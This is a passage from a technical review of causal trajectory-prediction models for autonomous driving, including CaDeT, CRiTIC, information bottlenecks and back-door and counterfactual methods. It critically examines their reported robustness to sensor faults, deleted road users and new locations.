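Pourkeshavarz and colleagues tested three kinds of change separately. They altered histories with an optimiser, tested on cities absent from the training data, and deleted road users that Roelofs and colleagues had labelled non-causal. In the table, "aimed at minADE" means that the attack was optimised directly to raise minADE, while the other attack had a different objective. All errors are minADE in metres.

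| Change | CaDeT, before and after | Other predictor, before and after | Similar to a sensor fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered histories, aimed at minADE | 0.701, 0.841 | Forecast-MAE: 0.712, 0.879 | Partly: positions are wrong, but in the worst way the optimiser finds |
| Altered histories, other objective | 0.701, 0.737 | Forecast-MAE: 0.712, 0.755 | Partly, for the same reason |
| Unseen cities | 0.713, 0.638 | Forecast-MAE: 0.837, 0.897 | No |
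| Non-causal road users deleted | 0.312, 0.327 | MTR: 0.384, 0.407 | Yes: the detector misses irrelevant road users |

The tests of CaDeT do not cover random position noise, missing frames, short histories, wrong headings or identity switches. They also do not include removing causal road users, which would show whether CaDeT makes little use of information about any neighbour.

The attack aimed at minADE raised CaDeT's error by 20% and Forecast-MAE's by 23% when both were trained on the full training set. With half the training data, the increases were 21% and 55%, respectively.

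Pourkeshavarz and colleagues emphasise a different measure, which takes the average absolute change in error per scene as a percentage of the clean error and subtracts it from 100%. The per-scene changes listed for this experiment cannot be right in 8 of 12 cases, because they are smaller than the change in mean error, which is mathematically impossible. For CaDeT with the full training set, the mean error rises by 0.140 m, but the listed per-scene change is 0.087 m. The mean errors are therefore safer to rely on, if they are correct themselves.

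The result for unseen cities is also puzzling. When CaDeT was trained on Miami, Pittsburgh and Austin and tested on the other three cities in Argoverse 2, its error was lower than when it was trained and tested on all six. The new cities may have been easier to predict, but Forecast-MAE's error was not lower there. The two tests use different scenes, so the difference in error does not isolate the effect of testing in new cities.

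CaDeT's advantage is clearest in the deletion test. Its mean error rose by 5%, and MTR's by 6%, but its individual forecasts changed much less than MTR's. The per-scene absolute change was 0.026 m for CaDeT and 0.075 m for MTR. When the predictors trained only on the path of Waymo's own vehicle, CaDeT's mean error rose by less than 1%. But with half of the training data, it rose by 13%, from 0.298 to 0.336 m.

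### Causal features or added randomness

All of these comparisons are between CaDeT and predictors with different network designs. To show that the causal component makes CaDeT robust, Pourkeshavarz and colleagues would have to run the fault tests on CaDeT without that component. They remove components in an ablation, but measure the effect only on clean Argoverse 2 data.

| Version | minADE | minFDE |
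|---|---|---|
| Network without causal components | 0.93 m | 1.57 m |
| With the two sets of attention weights | 0.88 m | 1.48 m |
| Also swapping spurious features at random between road users and times | 0.80 m | 1.37 m |
| Full CaDeT, with features perturbed as described | 0.71 m | 1.22 m |

The attention weights account for 0.05 m of the total 0.22 m reduction in minADE, and random swapping accounts for another 0.08 m. Replacing the random swaps with the perturbations from the supplement's algorithm reduces minADE by a further 0.09 m. Random swapping is the closest method in the study to plain augmentation. Together, it and the attention weights provide more than half of the improvement.

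The error on clean data falls by 24%, which is a reason to suspect that much of the improvement comes from random changes to the network's features. Giving up spurious correlations should not help much where they still hold, and most should hold here because the test data come from the same cities as the training data. Random feature changes are a common way to reduce overfitting, which would explain an improvement of this kind.

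*CaDeT* leaves out two useful comparisons. The first would add the same perturbations to all the features, without dividing them into causal and spurious. If this version did as well as CaDeT under faults, the division would be unnecessary. The second would train the same network with stationary neighbours randomly deleted, the simple rule that worked for Roelofs and colleagues.

According to the supplement to *CaDeT*, the method increases the training time per batch only slightly, from 183 to 201 milliseconds, and only the attention weights add computation at inference. CaDeT's accuracy on clean data was competitive in 2024, but newer predictors such as DeMo with PRF are now more accurate.

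### Later versions of the idea

Newer work keeps the basic approach but divides the features differently. *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats a fixed percentage of the map features as invariant and the rest as variable. It draws its intervention set from a standard normal distribution, without estimating how the features vary in the data. A decoder then combines the invariant features with equations of vehicle motion so that the predictor can work in a new domain without retraining. These equations could improve forecasts in the new domain even if dividing the features had no effect, so researchers would have to test the two parts separately to find the cause of any gain.

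The 2025 conference version of *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* applies its training loss, which ranks neighbours by their influence, to a more recent pedestrian predictor. The supplement reports consistent improvements on JRDB, a dataset for robots that move among people, with one indoor and one outdoor scene held out for testing. These held-out scenes test robustness to domain shift rather than to sensor faults.

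*CausalVAD* (2026) tests an end-to-end driving model under conditions closer to a sensor fault, setting the vehicle's own speed reading to zero or 100 m/s. It reports that the model remained robust and presents this as evidence that the model checks the speed against what the cameras show. But the paper also states that a valid causal model should become less certain or plan worse when the speed contradicts the positions, so both a good and a bad result could count as support. A model that gave the speed reading little weight would also remain robust.

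Jost and colleagues used the most informative design, running several existing predictors with and without an added information bottleneck, which is meant to let through only the information needed for the forecast. They see the same principle in CaDeT. Their bottleneck made the predictors less sensitive to both causal and non-causal road users, so it may simply have weakened the influence of all of them.

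Methods that compare environments also need data divided into suitable environments. *RiskTraf* (2026), a study of traffic flow, points out that traffic data do not come with such a division, and that invariance training brings limited gains when the division does not match the spurious correlations. Sorting recordings by the number of pedestrians might expose a false link between crosswalks and acceleration, but engineers would already have to suspect the link to choose that division.

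## Predictors that select which road users to heed

Other methods select among road users instead of features. They estimate which neighbours matter for the car they are forecasting and suppress information about the rest. They don't need recordings divided by location, and engineers can compare their selections with human judgement.

*Curb Your Attention* (Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues, 2024) describes CRiTIC, a causal trajectory prediction model that builds an explicit graph of which road users influence which others.

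### How CRiTIC builds its graph

CRiTIC first encodes each road user separately, using its history and the nearby map. A second network then compares these encodings and gives every pair of road users two scores between 0 and 1, one for each direction of influence. For example, a pedestrian's influence on an oncoming car may score high, while the car's influence on the pedestrian scores low.

Nobody labels the links, so the network has to learn them from their effect on the forecast. It could simply link everyone to everyone, and a penalty therefore keeps the graph sparse. If $q$ is the average probability of a link and $p$ a small target value, the penalty is

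$$q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

With $p=0.1$, it is zero when the network links 10% of pairs, 0.51 at 50% and 1.76 at 90%.

The forecasting part is a modified version of MTR. For each road user, MTR's transformer calculates attention weights that add up to 1 and mixes the information about all road users in these proportions. CRiTIC multiplies the weights $\Phi$ by the link scores $A$:

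$$(\Phi\odot A)\,V+\alpha\,\bigl(\Phi\odot(1-A)\bigr)\,N .$$

Here $V$ holds the information about the road users, $N$ is random noise, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Suppose an oncoming car's attention weights are 0.6 for a pedestrian and 0.4 for a parked car, and the link scores are 1 and 0. The pedestrian's information then enters with a weight of 0.6, and noise scaled by $0.4\alpha$ replaces the parked car's. Because noise makes the forecast worse, training tends to lower the attention weight on the parked car.

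In deployment, $\alpha$ is zero, so an unlinked neighbour contributes nothing. Engineers can still control the number of links by changing the minimum score for keeping one.

Training also includes a reconstruction task, in which a small network fills in hidden parts of the encoded histories from the remaining parts and the linked road users. The task is meant to favour informative links. It does not fill gaps in the tracks when the vehicle makes a forecast.

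### Predicting compared with intervening

CRiTIC's notion of cause is Granger causality, named after the economist Clive Granger. A road user $X$ Granger-causes the motion of $Y$ if $X$'s past improves the forecast of $Y$ beyond what $Y$'s own past provides:

$$\text{Var}(Y_{t+1}\mid X_{\le t},Y_{\le t})<\text{Var}(Y_{t+1}\mid Y_{\le t}).$$

In *One Thing Leads to Another*, Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) give a second condition, that the improvement must remain when the forecast also uses the other recorded signals. They contrast this with the definition based on interventions, under which $X$ is a cause of $Y$ if $p(Y\mid do(X=x))$ changes with $x$.

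CRiTIC builds on *Amortized Causal Discovery* (Löwe, Madras and colleagues, 2020), which trains one network to infer a separate graph for each recording. According to Löwe and colleagues, the two definitions agree if the data contain every relevant variable and no cause acts within a single time step. The second condition is fairly safe to assume at ten samples a second, because drivers take longer than a tenth of a second to react, but the first often fails in traffic.

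A car that stops in the next lane for a hidden pedestrian is a Granger cause of the oncoming car's stop, although removing it would not change what the oncoming driver does. If the sensors recorded the pedestrian perfectly, the stopped car might add no information and would then fail the second condition. It would become informative again if the record of the pedestrian were noisy or interrupted. The quality of the measurements therefore partly determines which neighbours count as Granger causes.

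This is an advantage for a predictor with faulty inputs, because CRiTIC's training favours keeping the stopped car, which a method that kept only interventional causes would discard. However, the human labels in CausalAgents identify road users who influence the driver, whereas CRiTIC's training rewards links to those who help the forecast, so a road user can meet one criterion and not the other.

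The same problem affects the example that Ahmadi and colleagues use to motivate CRiTIC. Two cars move alike until they reach a junction, where one turns left, and an ordinary predictor may predict that it will keep following the other. But if such cars usually take the same route, the other car's past improves the forecast on average, so Granger causality alone gives no reason to ignore it. Ahmadi and colleagues leave confounders to future work.

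### CRiTIC in the deletion test

Ahmadi and colleagues deleted every road user that the CausalAgents labels mark as non-causal. The table shows the results for predictors trained only to forecast the path of Waymo's own vehicle. CRiTIC appears twice, once with 20% of all possible links and once with 4%.

| Predictor | Clean minADE | minADE after deletion | Per-scene absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
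| SceneTransformer | 0.250 m | 0.265 m | 0.067 m (26.8%) |
| MTR | 0.339 m | 0.360 m | 0.073 m (21.5%) |
| CRiTIC, 20% of links | 0.362 m | 0.380 m | 0.058 m (16.0%) |
| CRiTIC, 4% of links | 0.389 m | 0.399 m | 0.039 m (9.9%) |

The paper's headline improvement in robustness, up to 54%, is the relative drop from 21.5% to 9.9%. CRiTIC's forecasts change less than MTR's when irrelevant road users are deleted, but they are less accurate both before and after the deletion. Even after the deletion, MTR's error is 0.360 m, slightly lower than that of either version of CRiTIC on complete scenes.

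The results were similar for predictors also trained to forecast other road users. After the deletion, MTR's error was 0.407 m, compared with 0.413 m for CRiTIC with 20% of links and 0.441 m with 4%. MTR is therefore the better choice in each of these comparisons if the goal is a smaller error after deletion. CRiTIC might still be useful where steady forecasts matter more, for instance if parked cars keep dropping in and out of the detector's output.

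An ablation shows what the graph contributes, because it compares versions of the same network. It uses the predictors trained on several road users.

| Version | Clean minADE | Per-scene absolute change | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the graph | 0.385 m | 23.6% | – |
| With the graph | 0.391 m | 15.7% | 0.348 |
| With the graph and the reconstruction task | 0.395 m | 15.4% | 0.373 |

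In metres, the per-scene change falls by a third, from about 0.091 to 0.061 m, while the clean error rises by 2.6%. Nearly all of the added stability comes from the graph. Ahmadi and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy justifiable and suggest that the version without the graph is slightly more accurate because it overfits to spurious correlations. They do not report the error after deletion in the ablation, so it does not show whether the graph reduces the error when this fault occurs.

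The last column is the area under the precision-recall curve. It is 1 if the network ranks every causal road user above every non-causal one. Random scores would give roughly the share of causal road users, which is 13% in an average scene. At 0.373, CRiTIC's graph agrees with the labels much better than chance but still differs from them often. Some of the differences may involve neighbours that are useful for predicting the car's motion but don't influence it.

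CRiTIC was more stable than the predictors Ahmadi and colleagues compared it with even when they kept every link, which turns the selection off. Selection during prediction is therefore also not the whole explanation for its stability. They suggest that training with limited attention taught the network to concentrate on relevant road users. The random noise that replaces unlinked neighbours during training may also have helped. Training the same network with randomly chosen links would separate the two explanations.

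Ahmadi and colleagues did not compare CRiTIC with MTR trained on scenes with some neighbours deleted. They preferred a method that needs no handwritten rule for which neighbours to delete. But Roelofs and colleagues had success with a simple rule, deleting stationary neighbours during training, and this would have been a strong baseline.

### A perfect score for ignoring everyone

Ahmadi and colleagues point out that a predictor that ignores other road users would score 100% for robustness in this test. They advise against discussing robustness to deletion without considering how much attention a model gives to others. They say engineers should treat the number of links as a trade-off and set it through a safety analysis, which the paper does not attempt. In the first table, keeping 4% of links instead of 20% reduces the per-scene change by a third and raises the clean error by 7%.

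The ControlledShifts benchmark by Navarro and colleagues addresses this problem with two scores. The quality score compares a predictor's errors with those of a simple model that receives no map or information about neighbours. The stability score compares the predictor's errors with those it makes when training and test scenes are split at random. Higher is better for both, and a stability of 1 means no loss relative to the random split.

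On the crowded scenes with non-causal road users deleted, Wayformer was more accurate than the simple model, with a minADE of 1.13 m compared with 5.13 m. The simple model had the higher stability, 0.954 compared with 0.917. Wayformer's quality score was 3.1 and the simple model's was 1, so of these two scores, only quality ranks the more accurate model higher.

Researchers can also directly measure how much a model relies on an input by removing it. *Robust Human Trajectory Prediction via Self-Supervised Skeleton Representation Learning* (2026) does this for pedestrian predictors that use people's joint positions. Removing the joint positions from clean data increased the error of the paper's new model more than twice as much as that of a standard model. The standard model relied less on the joint positions, so it could appear more robust when some of them were missing.

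The matching experiment for CRiTIC would delete the causal road users. A large increase in error would show that the model uses them. Ahmadi and colleagues do not report this test, so CRiTIC may respond less to irrelevant road users partly because it responds less to all road users.

This matters because predictors may already underestimate the influence of other road users. In Liu and colleagues' simulated crowds, predictors made their largest errors on relevant neighbours, especially those whose influence passes through someone else. A penalty on links could make such errors worse. CRiTIC can pass information along a chain of links, from the first car in a queue to the second and then to the third, but only if its graph keeps each link.

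Training a model to rank neighbours by their influence may work better than only training it to ignore those with none. Liu and colleagues tested both approaches on recordings of basketball players, adding simulated pedestrians to the training data. Without simulated data, the average error was 0.562 m. Adding the simulated scenes gave an error of 0.567 m, and removing non-causal people from those scenes gave about the same error (0.569 m). When they also trained the network to rank neighbours by influence, the error was 0.544 m.

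### CRiTIC at new locations

Ahmadi and colleagues also tested CRiTIC on INTERACTION, a dataset of driving at 11 locations around the world. The predictors received one second of history and forecast the next three. The test locations and traffic scenarios differed from those in training.

| Predictor | Measure | Training locations | New locations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | Average error | 0.14 m | 0.42 m | 0.28 m |
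| CRiTIC | Average error | 0.19 m | 0.39 m | 0.20 m |
| MTR | Final error | 0.34 m | 1.07 m | 0.73 m |
| CRiTIC | Final error | 0.51 m | 1.07 m | 0.56 m |

CRiTIC's abstract claims an improvement of up to 29% in cross-domain performance. This figure refers to the gap in average error between the training and new locations, which is 0.08 m smaller for CRiTIC than for MTR. CRiTIC's lower error at the new locations accounts for 0.03 m of that difference, and its higher error at the training locations accounts for the other 0.05 m. At the new locations, its average error is only 7% lower than MTR's, and its final error is the same. CRiTIC's gap in final error is also smaller, but only because its final error is higher at the training locations.

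Ahmadi and colleagues suspect that non-causal road users contribute to the domain shift and that CRiTIC performs better because it depends on them less. The version of CRiTIC without its graph would be the right comparison, but the paper does not include it in this test.

### CRiTIC and faulty measurements

A search of the literature found no test of CRiTIC with position noise or missing frames. The closest evidence comes from the earlier method by Löwe and colleagues, which they tested on simulated systems with known links.

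Löwe and colleagues added Gaussian noise to recordings of five coupled oscillators and measured how well the network distinguished real links from absent ones. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a real link ranks above an absent one, so random guessing gives 0.5. The network scored 0.952 without noise. At a noise level of 0.2, a third of the data's standard deviation, its score fell to about what the older methods achieved without noise, between 0.50 and 0.65. The network was trained and tested at the same noise level, so unfamiliar noise doesn't explain the drop.

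CRiTIC uses a different network and real traffic data, so these figures don't indicate how much noise would degrade its graph. But they show that noise can disrupt the selection of road users. If a noisy track makes a parked car appear to move, CRiTIC may link it to the oncoming car, or it may drop the pedestrian who matters. An ordinary transformer can make similar mistakes with its attention weights, but CRiTIC completely discards information that falls below its threshold.

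In simulations, Löwe and colleagues also hid one of five moving particles, which is analogous to missing a road user. The network became worse at finding the links among the other four, especially when the hidden particle influenced more of them. An extended version that estimated the hidden particle's path lost much less accuracy. CRiTIC does not include this extension.

### A limit on information from neighbours

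Jost and colleagues limit how much information about the neighbours reaches the forecast, without deciding for each one whether it is a cause. Their conditional information bottleneck is a module that engineers can add to an existing predictor. It compresses the encoded information about the surrounding road users, $S$, into a shorter summary, $T$. It also receives the history of the car to be predicted, $H$. If $Y$ is that car's future, training minimises

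$$-I(Y;T\mid H)+\beta\,I(S;T\mid H).$$

$I(A;B\mid H)$ is the amount that $A$ reveals about $B$ once $H$ is known. The first term rewards the summary for information about the future that the car's own history does not provide. The second penalises everything the summary retains about the neighbours, with strength $\beta$. Jost and colleagues tried values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 100.

A pedestrian on the crosswalk is worth including in the summary when the oncoming car is still moving at full speed, but the summary can leave her out if the car is already braking hard, because she may then add little to the forecast. A parked car 80 m away is rarely worth including.

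NATRA, which denoises motion histories, makes a similar trade-off for the noisy track of the road user being predicted. The bottleneck by Jost and colleagues compresses only information about the neighbours, so errors in the predicted car's own track can still affect the forecast.

They trained each predictor several times with and without the module. The last two columns of the table show how much minADE rises when all neighbours are deleted, which indicates how much the predictor benefits from neighbour information.

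| Predictor | minADE, original | minADE, with bottleneck | Rise without neighbours, original | Rise without neighbours, with bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-EANet | 1.053 m | 1.042 m | 0.063 m | 0.067 m |
| LAformer | 0.948 m | 0.985 m | 0.076 m | 0.047 m |
| MTR | 0.700 m | 0.683 m | 0.193 m | 0.172 m |
| EDA | 0.673 m | 0.669 m | 0.168 m | 0.171 m |
| BeTop | 0.988 m | 1.018 m | 0.233 m | 0.223 m |

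The figures for MTR and EDA cover only scenes with at most 24 neighbours. Across the full validation set, the bottleneck reduced MTR's error from 0.673 to 0.664 m and EDA's from 0.654 to 0.640 m. These gains are small but larger than the typical variation between training runs, whereas Q-EANet's gain is about the same size as that variation.

The module does not always improve accuracy. LAformer became less accurate with it, and so did BeTop, which forecasts the paths of two interacting vehicles together. BeTop's miss rate rose from 29.8% to 31.8%.

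Jost and colleagues write that MTR and EDA benefited more from information about neighbours with the bottleneck than without it, and they take this as a sign that the models used that information more selectively. Their table supports the larger benefit only weakly for EDA and contradicts it for MTR, but the errors without neighbours vary too much between runs for a firm conclusion.

### The bottleneck under noise and deletion

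Jost and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the input tracks of the two nuScenes predictors. At the higher noise level, 0.4, the bottleneck reduced the per-scene absolute change in Q-EANet's error from 1.48% to 1.33% of the clean error. This reduction could be chance, because the standard deviation between training runs was 0.15 percentage points for both versions. LAformer's change fell clearly, from 2.06% to 0.71%.

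But the bottleneck raised LAformer's clean error by 0.037 m while reducing its per-scene change by only about 0.013 m. Noise cannot change the average error by more than the per-scene absolute change, so under noise the original LAformer's error is at most about 0.968 m, and the error with the bottleneck is at least 0.978 m. The original model therefore remains more accurate even at the higher noise level.

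With the bottleneck, information about neighbours also improved LAformer's predictions less, by 0.047 m instead of 0.076 m. This suggests that LAformer became more stable partly by relying less on its neighbours, as CRiTIC does when its graph has fewer links.

The test was also fairly mild because nuScenes has only two samples a second. At that rate, an independent position error distorts the speed calculated between neighbouring samples a fifth as much as at ten samples a second. Stronger noise might have shown a larger benefit, or a lower error with the bottleneck.

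In the deletion test, the two Waymo predictors changed less with the bottleneck, whichever group Jost and colleagues deleted.

| Predictor | Causal road users deleted | Non-causal road users deleted |
|---|---|---|
| MTR | 61.7% | 12.7% |
| MTR with bottleneck | 58.1% | 11.6% |
| EDA | 72.7% | 17.0% |
| EDA with bottleneck | 65.6% | 14.8% |

Adding the bottleneck hardly changed the ratio between the middle and last columns. MTR responded 4.9 times as strongly to the loss of causal road users as to the loss of non-causal ones before, and 5.0 times after. For EDA, the ratio went from 4.3 to 4.4. If the bottleneck had made the predictors ignore only irrelevant neighbours, the last column should have fallen much more than the middle one.

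Jost and colleagues similarly conclude from their attribution study that the bottleneck does not improve the models' ability to distinguish causal from non-causal road users. With it, separately trained copies of MTR still differed in which neighbours helped. Causal road users did not help more often than without the bottleneck, and the results for non-causal ones still matched chance.

They did find that some causal road users helped more. These road users improved the forecast in all five copies of MTR, and their average contribution to the negative log-likelihood fell from about −0.5 to about −3, where lower is better. The models may therefore have made better use of a few important neighbours without getting better at identifying them.

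### Newer ways to select neighbours

Some recent predictors select neighbours only to improve accuracy, without calling them causes. *TIGFlow-GRPO* (2026) keeps the neighbours most relevant to the predicted road user and gives each one its own gate. In ordinary attention, the weights sum to 1, so each added neighbour reduces the others' share. With separate gates, a pedestrian and a cyclist can both strongly influence the forecast.

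*SRA* (2026) keeps a fixed number of neighbours and tests different numbers on recordings of basketball games. With MoFlow, one of the three predictors tested, the average error was 0.703 with three neighbours, 0.695 with five and 0.704 with ten. Each scene contains only 11 moving objects, so ten neighbours is all of them, and leaving out half reduced the error by just 1%. A fixed number may suit basketball better than traffic, where a car can have one relevant neighbour on a quiet road and a dozen at a busy crosswalk.

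*Causally-Aware Hierarchical Graph Neural Networks for Robust Trajectory Prediction* (2026) presents CHGNet, a newer causal method that models causal links between vehicles and suppresses spurious correlations. Its abstract describes the predictor as "resilient to imperfect tracklets", meaning short or faulty pieces of track. But according to the abstract, a different component, a transformer that uses lane information, reduces the effect of deviations in the tracks. Showing that the causal component contributes to this robustness would require running CHGNet on the same imperfect tracks with and without that component.

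## Predictors that use back-door adjustment and counterfactuals

Besides selecting features or neighbours, which discards part of the input, causal methods can use formulas to remove a confounder's influence from an estimate. Wang and colleagues based the predictor in *Beyond Patterns* on two of these, back-door adjustment and counterfactual analysis. They tested it with missing frames and a form of noise, and its error rose less than that of ordinary predictors. This result can be credited to causality only if the network really applies the formulas and its causal parts account for the smaller rise in error.

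### Averaging over a confounder

Suppose the road layout $S$ influences both a car's history $X$ and its future $Y$, as a crosswalk does when drivers slow down for it and then stop. A forecast from the history alone averages over the layouts that usually accompany such a history:

$$P(Y\mid X)=\sum_s P(Y\mid X,s)\,P(s\mid X).$$

Back-door adjustment weights each layout by how common it is overall:

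$$P(Y\mid do(X))=\sum_s P(Y\mid X,s)\,P(s).$$

The "back door" is the indirect path from $X$ to $Y$ through $S$. The new weights close it by treating $S$ as if it had no influence on $X$, as *Causal Reasoning Meets Visual Representation Learning* (2022) explains. (Jost and colleagues use "confounding agent" in another sense, for a neighbour whose removal improves the forecast.)

The derivation in *Towards Robust Trajectory Representations* (2024) assumes that setting $X$ does not change $S$. It also assumes that, once $S$ is known, a history that someone imposes has the same consequences as one that arises by itself. The second assumption fails if an unmeasured confounder remains, such as whether the driver is drunk.

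In a small example, 20 of 100 recorded cars are near a crosswalk. Of these 20, 16 approach slowly, and so do 4 of the other 80. Slow cars stop 90% of the time near a crosswalk and 10% of the time elsewhere.

| Forecast for a slow car | Weight given to "crosswalk" | Probability of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, layout unknown | 0.8 | 0.74 |
| Back-door adjustment | 0.2 | 0.26 |
| Equal weights for both layouts | 0.5 | 0.50 |
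| Layout known: crosswalk | 1 | 0.90 |
| Layout known: no crosswalk | 0 | 0.10 |

The adjusted value of 0.26 is the share of randomly chosen cars that would stop if someone forced them to approach slowly. An autonomous vehicle only observes other cars, and 74% of those it sees approaching slowly will stop. The adjusted forecast would be correct in a city where crosswalks were equally common but drivers' approach speed was unrelated to them.

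A predictor that receives the map can do better than any of the averages. Cars at a crosswalk all share the same layout, so the layout cannot create a correlation between slowing down and stopping among them. Averaging over other layouts would only discard the map's information.

### Learned environments

For pedestrians, the confounder may be the social environment, such as how crowded a place is. Ge, Song and Huang (2023), in *Causal Intervention for Human Trajectory Prediction with Cross Attention Mechanism*, point out that the social environment has no agreed definition and that nobody knows how often each kind occurs. They represent it with a dictionary of 32 learned vectors $s_i$ and give each a probability of 1/32. In the example above, equal weights gave 0.50 instead of the correct adjusted value of 0.26.

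Their network combines the vectors by attention:

$$z=W_o\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q^{\top}k_i}{\sqrt d}\right)v_i\,P(s_i).$$

Here $q$ comes from the pedestrian's history and surroundings, $k_i$ and $v_i$ come from dictionary vector $s_i$, and $W_o$ is a learned matrix. Since $P(s_i)$ is the same for every vector, it only rescales the result. The softmax weights each vector, and these weights depend on the history, like the weights $P(s\mid X)$ that back-door adjustment is meant to replace. The network could learn to weight all vectors equally, but its training doesn't require this.

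On ETH/UCY, the module reduced the average error of STGAT, the recurrent pedestrian predictor, from 0.47 to 0.42 m for the best of 20 paths. Three other predictors improved by 0.03 or 0.04 m. When Ge and colleagues used ordinary self-attention instead, STGAT's error was 0.47 m again, and they conclude that the gain comes from causal intervention. But ordinary self-attention has no dictionary, so the comparison shows only that the dictionary helps, and it may help simply as extra memory. The gain also depended on the dictionary's size, as the error was 0.46 m with 16 vectors and 0.45 m with 64.

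*C²INet* (2024) samples values for the environment instead of learning a fixed list. The network computes the sampling distribution from the observed history, so the sampled values also depend on $X$.

### Subtracting the forecast from a blank history

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Human Trajectory Prediction via Counterfactual Analysis*, run the predictor twice, once with the real history $X$ and once with a blank one, $x'$. The surroundings $E$ stay the same, and the final forecast is the difference:

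$$\hat{Y}_{\text{causal}}=F(X,E)-F(x',E).$$

If most people in the training data turned left at crossroads, the network might forecast a position 3 m to the left when given the real history and 2 m to the left when given the blank one. The 2 m reflect the crossroads alone, so the method subtracts them and forecasts 1 m to the left.

The surroundings can also be a real cause of future motion. A pedestrian on a crosswalk makes an oncoming car brake whatever the car's history, and the subtraction removes that effect from the forecast too. Chen and colleagues include an arrow from the environment to the future in their own causal graph. A neural network can keep some of this information if the effect of the surroundings depends on the history, but a linear model loses all of it.

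This is a reason to doubt that the method helps with sensor noise. In the speed example with a noisy sensor, using data from the neighbouring car reduced the mean squared error from 0.5 to 0.33. In a linear model, the subtraction cancels the neighbour's contribution, so the forecast depends entirely on the noisy history and the error returns to 0.5.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on clean pedestrian data from ETH/UCY, using zeros as the blank history. It lowered STGAT's average error from 0.47 to 0.40 m and that of Social-STGCNN, a convolutional predictor, from 0.45 to 0.43 m. STGAT's error was 0.44 m when they used the average of all histories instead of zeros, and 0.42 m when they used random values during training. The second run added only about 2% to STGAT's computing time.

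The code for the counterfactual method is public, so others could check the result. Ge and colleagues measured an error of 0.43 m with the counterfactual version and 0.47 m with plain STGAT, a reduction of 0.04 m rather than the 0.07 m first reported. STGAT's originally published error was also 0.43 m. In a test by Shirahmad Gale Bagi and colleagues, the method did no better than ordinary training at the highest level of the noise variable.

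"Counterfactual" usually has a stricter meaning. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) is about predicting, from a complete recording of a drive, what the camera would have recorded if the vehicle had, for example, braked earlier. The prediction has to fit that particular drive, including what the recording shows about the other road users. A blank history does not describe anything the pedestrian could have done differently in the recorded scene.

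Researchers can run real interventions on driving software by changing its input. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) places one object at a time in an empty scene and records how the vehicle's planned path changes. Adding objects reveals causes that deleting them one by one would miss. For example, when two pedestrians are on the same crosswalk, deleting one may not change the path because the vehicle must still yield to the other.

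### How Wang and colleagues combine the two

The causal graph in *Beyond Patterns* has four variables: the target car's history $X$, its future $Y$, the map $S$ and the neighbouring road users $T$. The map influences the other three, and both the history and the neighbours influence the future. Wang and colleagues call the map and the neighbours confounders. They use back-door adjustment for the map and counterfactual subtraction for the neighbours.

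The graph as described has no arrow from the neighbours to the target's history, so the neighbours would not confound the link between history and future. In traffic they probably do confound it, since a slow car ahead affects both. The usual remedy is to include the neighbours in the input, which the predictor already does.

For the map, Wang and colleagues train a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic data. It starts from the encoded map of the current scene, adds noise until the road structure is gone, then reconstructs a typical road from the noise. Repeating this $n$ times gives $n$ sets of map features, each weighted $1/n$.

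Equal weights are correct if the generated maps are drawn at random from all the maps in the data, because common layouts then appear more often. But Wang and colleagues describe $n$ as an assumed number of environmental categories, and categories should be weighted equally only if they are equally common.

The generated maps also may not be random draws. The network receives the real map as well, as a top-down image. When Wang and colleagues removed this image, minADE on nuScenes rose only from 1.17 to 1.27 m. PGP, an ordinary predictor that follows the lanes on the map, has the same error. A network that received only random roads would probably do much worse, so the generated features seem to retain information about the actual road, unless the network also receives the original map features by another route.

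This is good for accuracy but differs from the formula. With the real map available, the network can still learn to associate slow approaches with crosswalks. It also combines features before it generates a path, whereas the formula averages forecasts made separately for each map.

For the neighbours, the network replaces the target's history with zeros, runs two of its modules again and subtracts the result, as Chen and colleagues do. An all-zero history is not representative of how cars drive. If the coordinates are relative to the car's current position, the zeros describe a parked car, so the subtraction removes what the network would forecast for a parked car in the same traffic.

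The design borrows ideas from both formulas but does not calculate the quantities they define. It could still predict well, but that has to be judged from the test results.

### Noise and deleted frames on nuScenes

The table gives minADE for five predicted paths. The relative degradation, in brackets, is calculated from the published errors. DEMO is a different predictor from the DeMo tested on Argoverse 2. *Beyond Patterns* lists no clean error for Q-EANet.

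| Predictor | Clean | Noise, $\alpha=8$ | Noise, $\alpha=16$ | 20% of frames zeroed | 40% of frames zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGP | 1.27 m | 1.56 m (23%) | 1.64 m (29%) | 1.49 m (17%) | 1.58 m (24%) |
| Q-EANet | – | 1.44 m | 1.50 m | 1.36 m | 1.40 m |
| DEMO | 1.20 m | 1.49 m (24%) | 1.55 m (29%) | 1.31 m (9%) | 1.39 m (16%) |
| NEST | 1.18 m | 1.45 m (23%) | 1.59 m (35%) | 1.29 m (9%) | 1.37 m (16%) |
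| Wang and colleagues | 1.17 m | 1.32 m (13%) | 1.40 m (20%) | 1.23 m (5%) | 1.26 m (8%) |

Unlike CRiTIC, this causal predictor has both the smallest relative degradation and the lowest error under every fault. The final error follows a similar pattern, rising by 6% for the causal predictor and 18% for NEST with 40% of the frames zeroed.

On clean data, the causal predictor and NEST are almost equally accurate, with final errors of 6.71 m and 6.87 m respectively. The difference is 2.3%, although *Beyond Patterns* claims in its text an improvement of at least 4%. The causal predictor also had the lowest or joint lowest errors in tests without added faults on NGSIM, HighD and MoCAD. At 5 seconds on NGSIM, for example, its error was 2.87 m, compared with 3.02 m for the next best predictor.

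Part of the other predictors' apparent degradation may come from imperfect reproduction if Wang and colleagues took the clean errors from earlier publications but ran the predictors themselves for the fault tests. For example, Chen and colleagues ran STGAT's own code and got an error of 0.47 m instead of the published 0.43 m. This 9% difference occurred without any fault and is as large as NEST's degradation with 20% of the frames zeroed.

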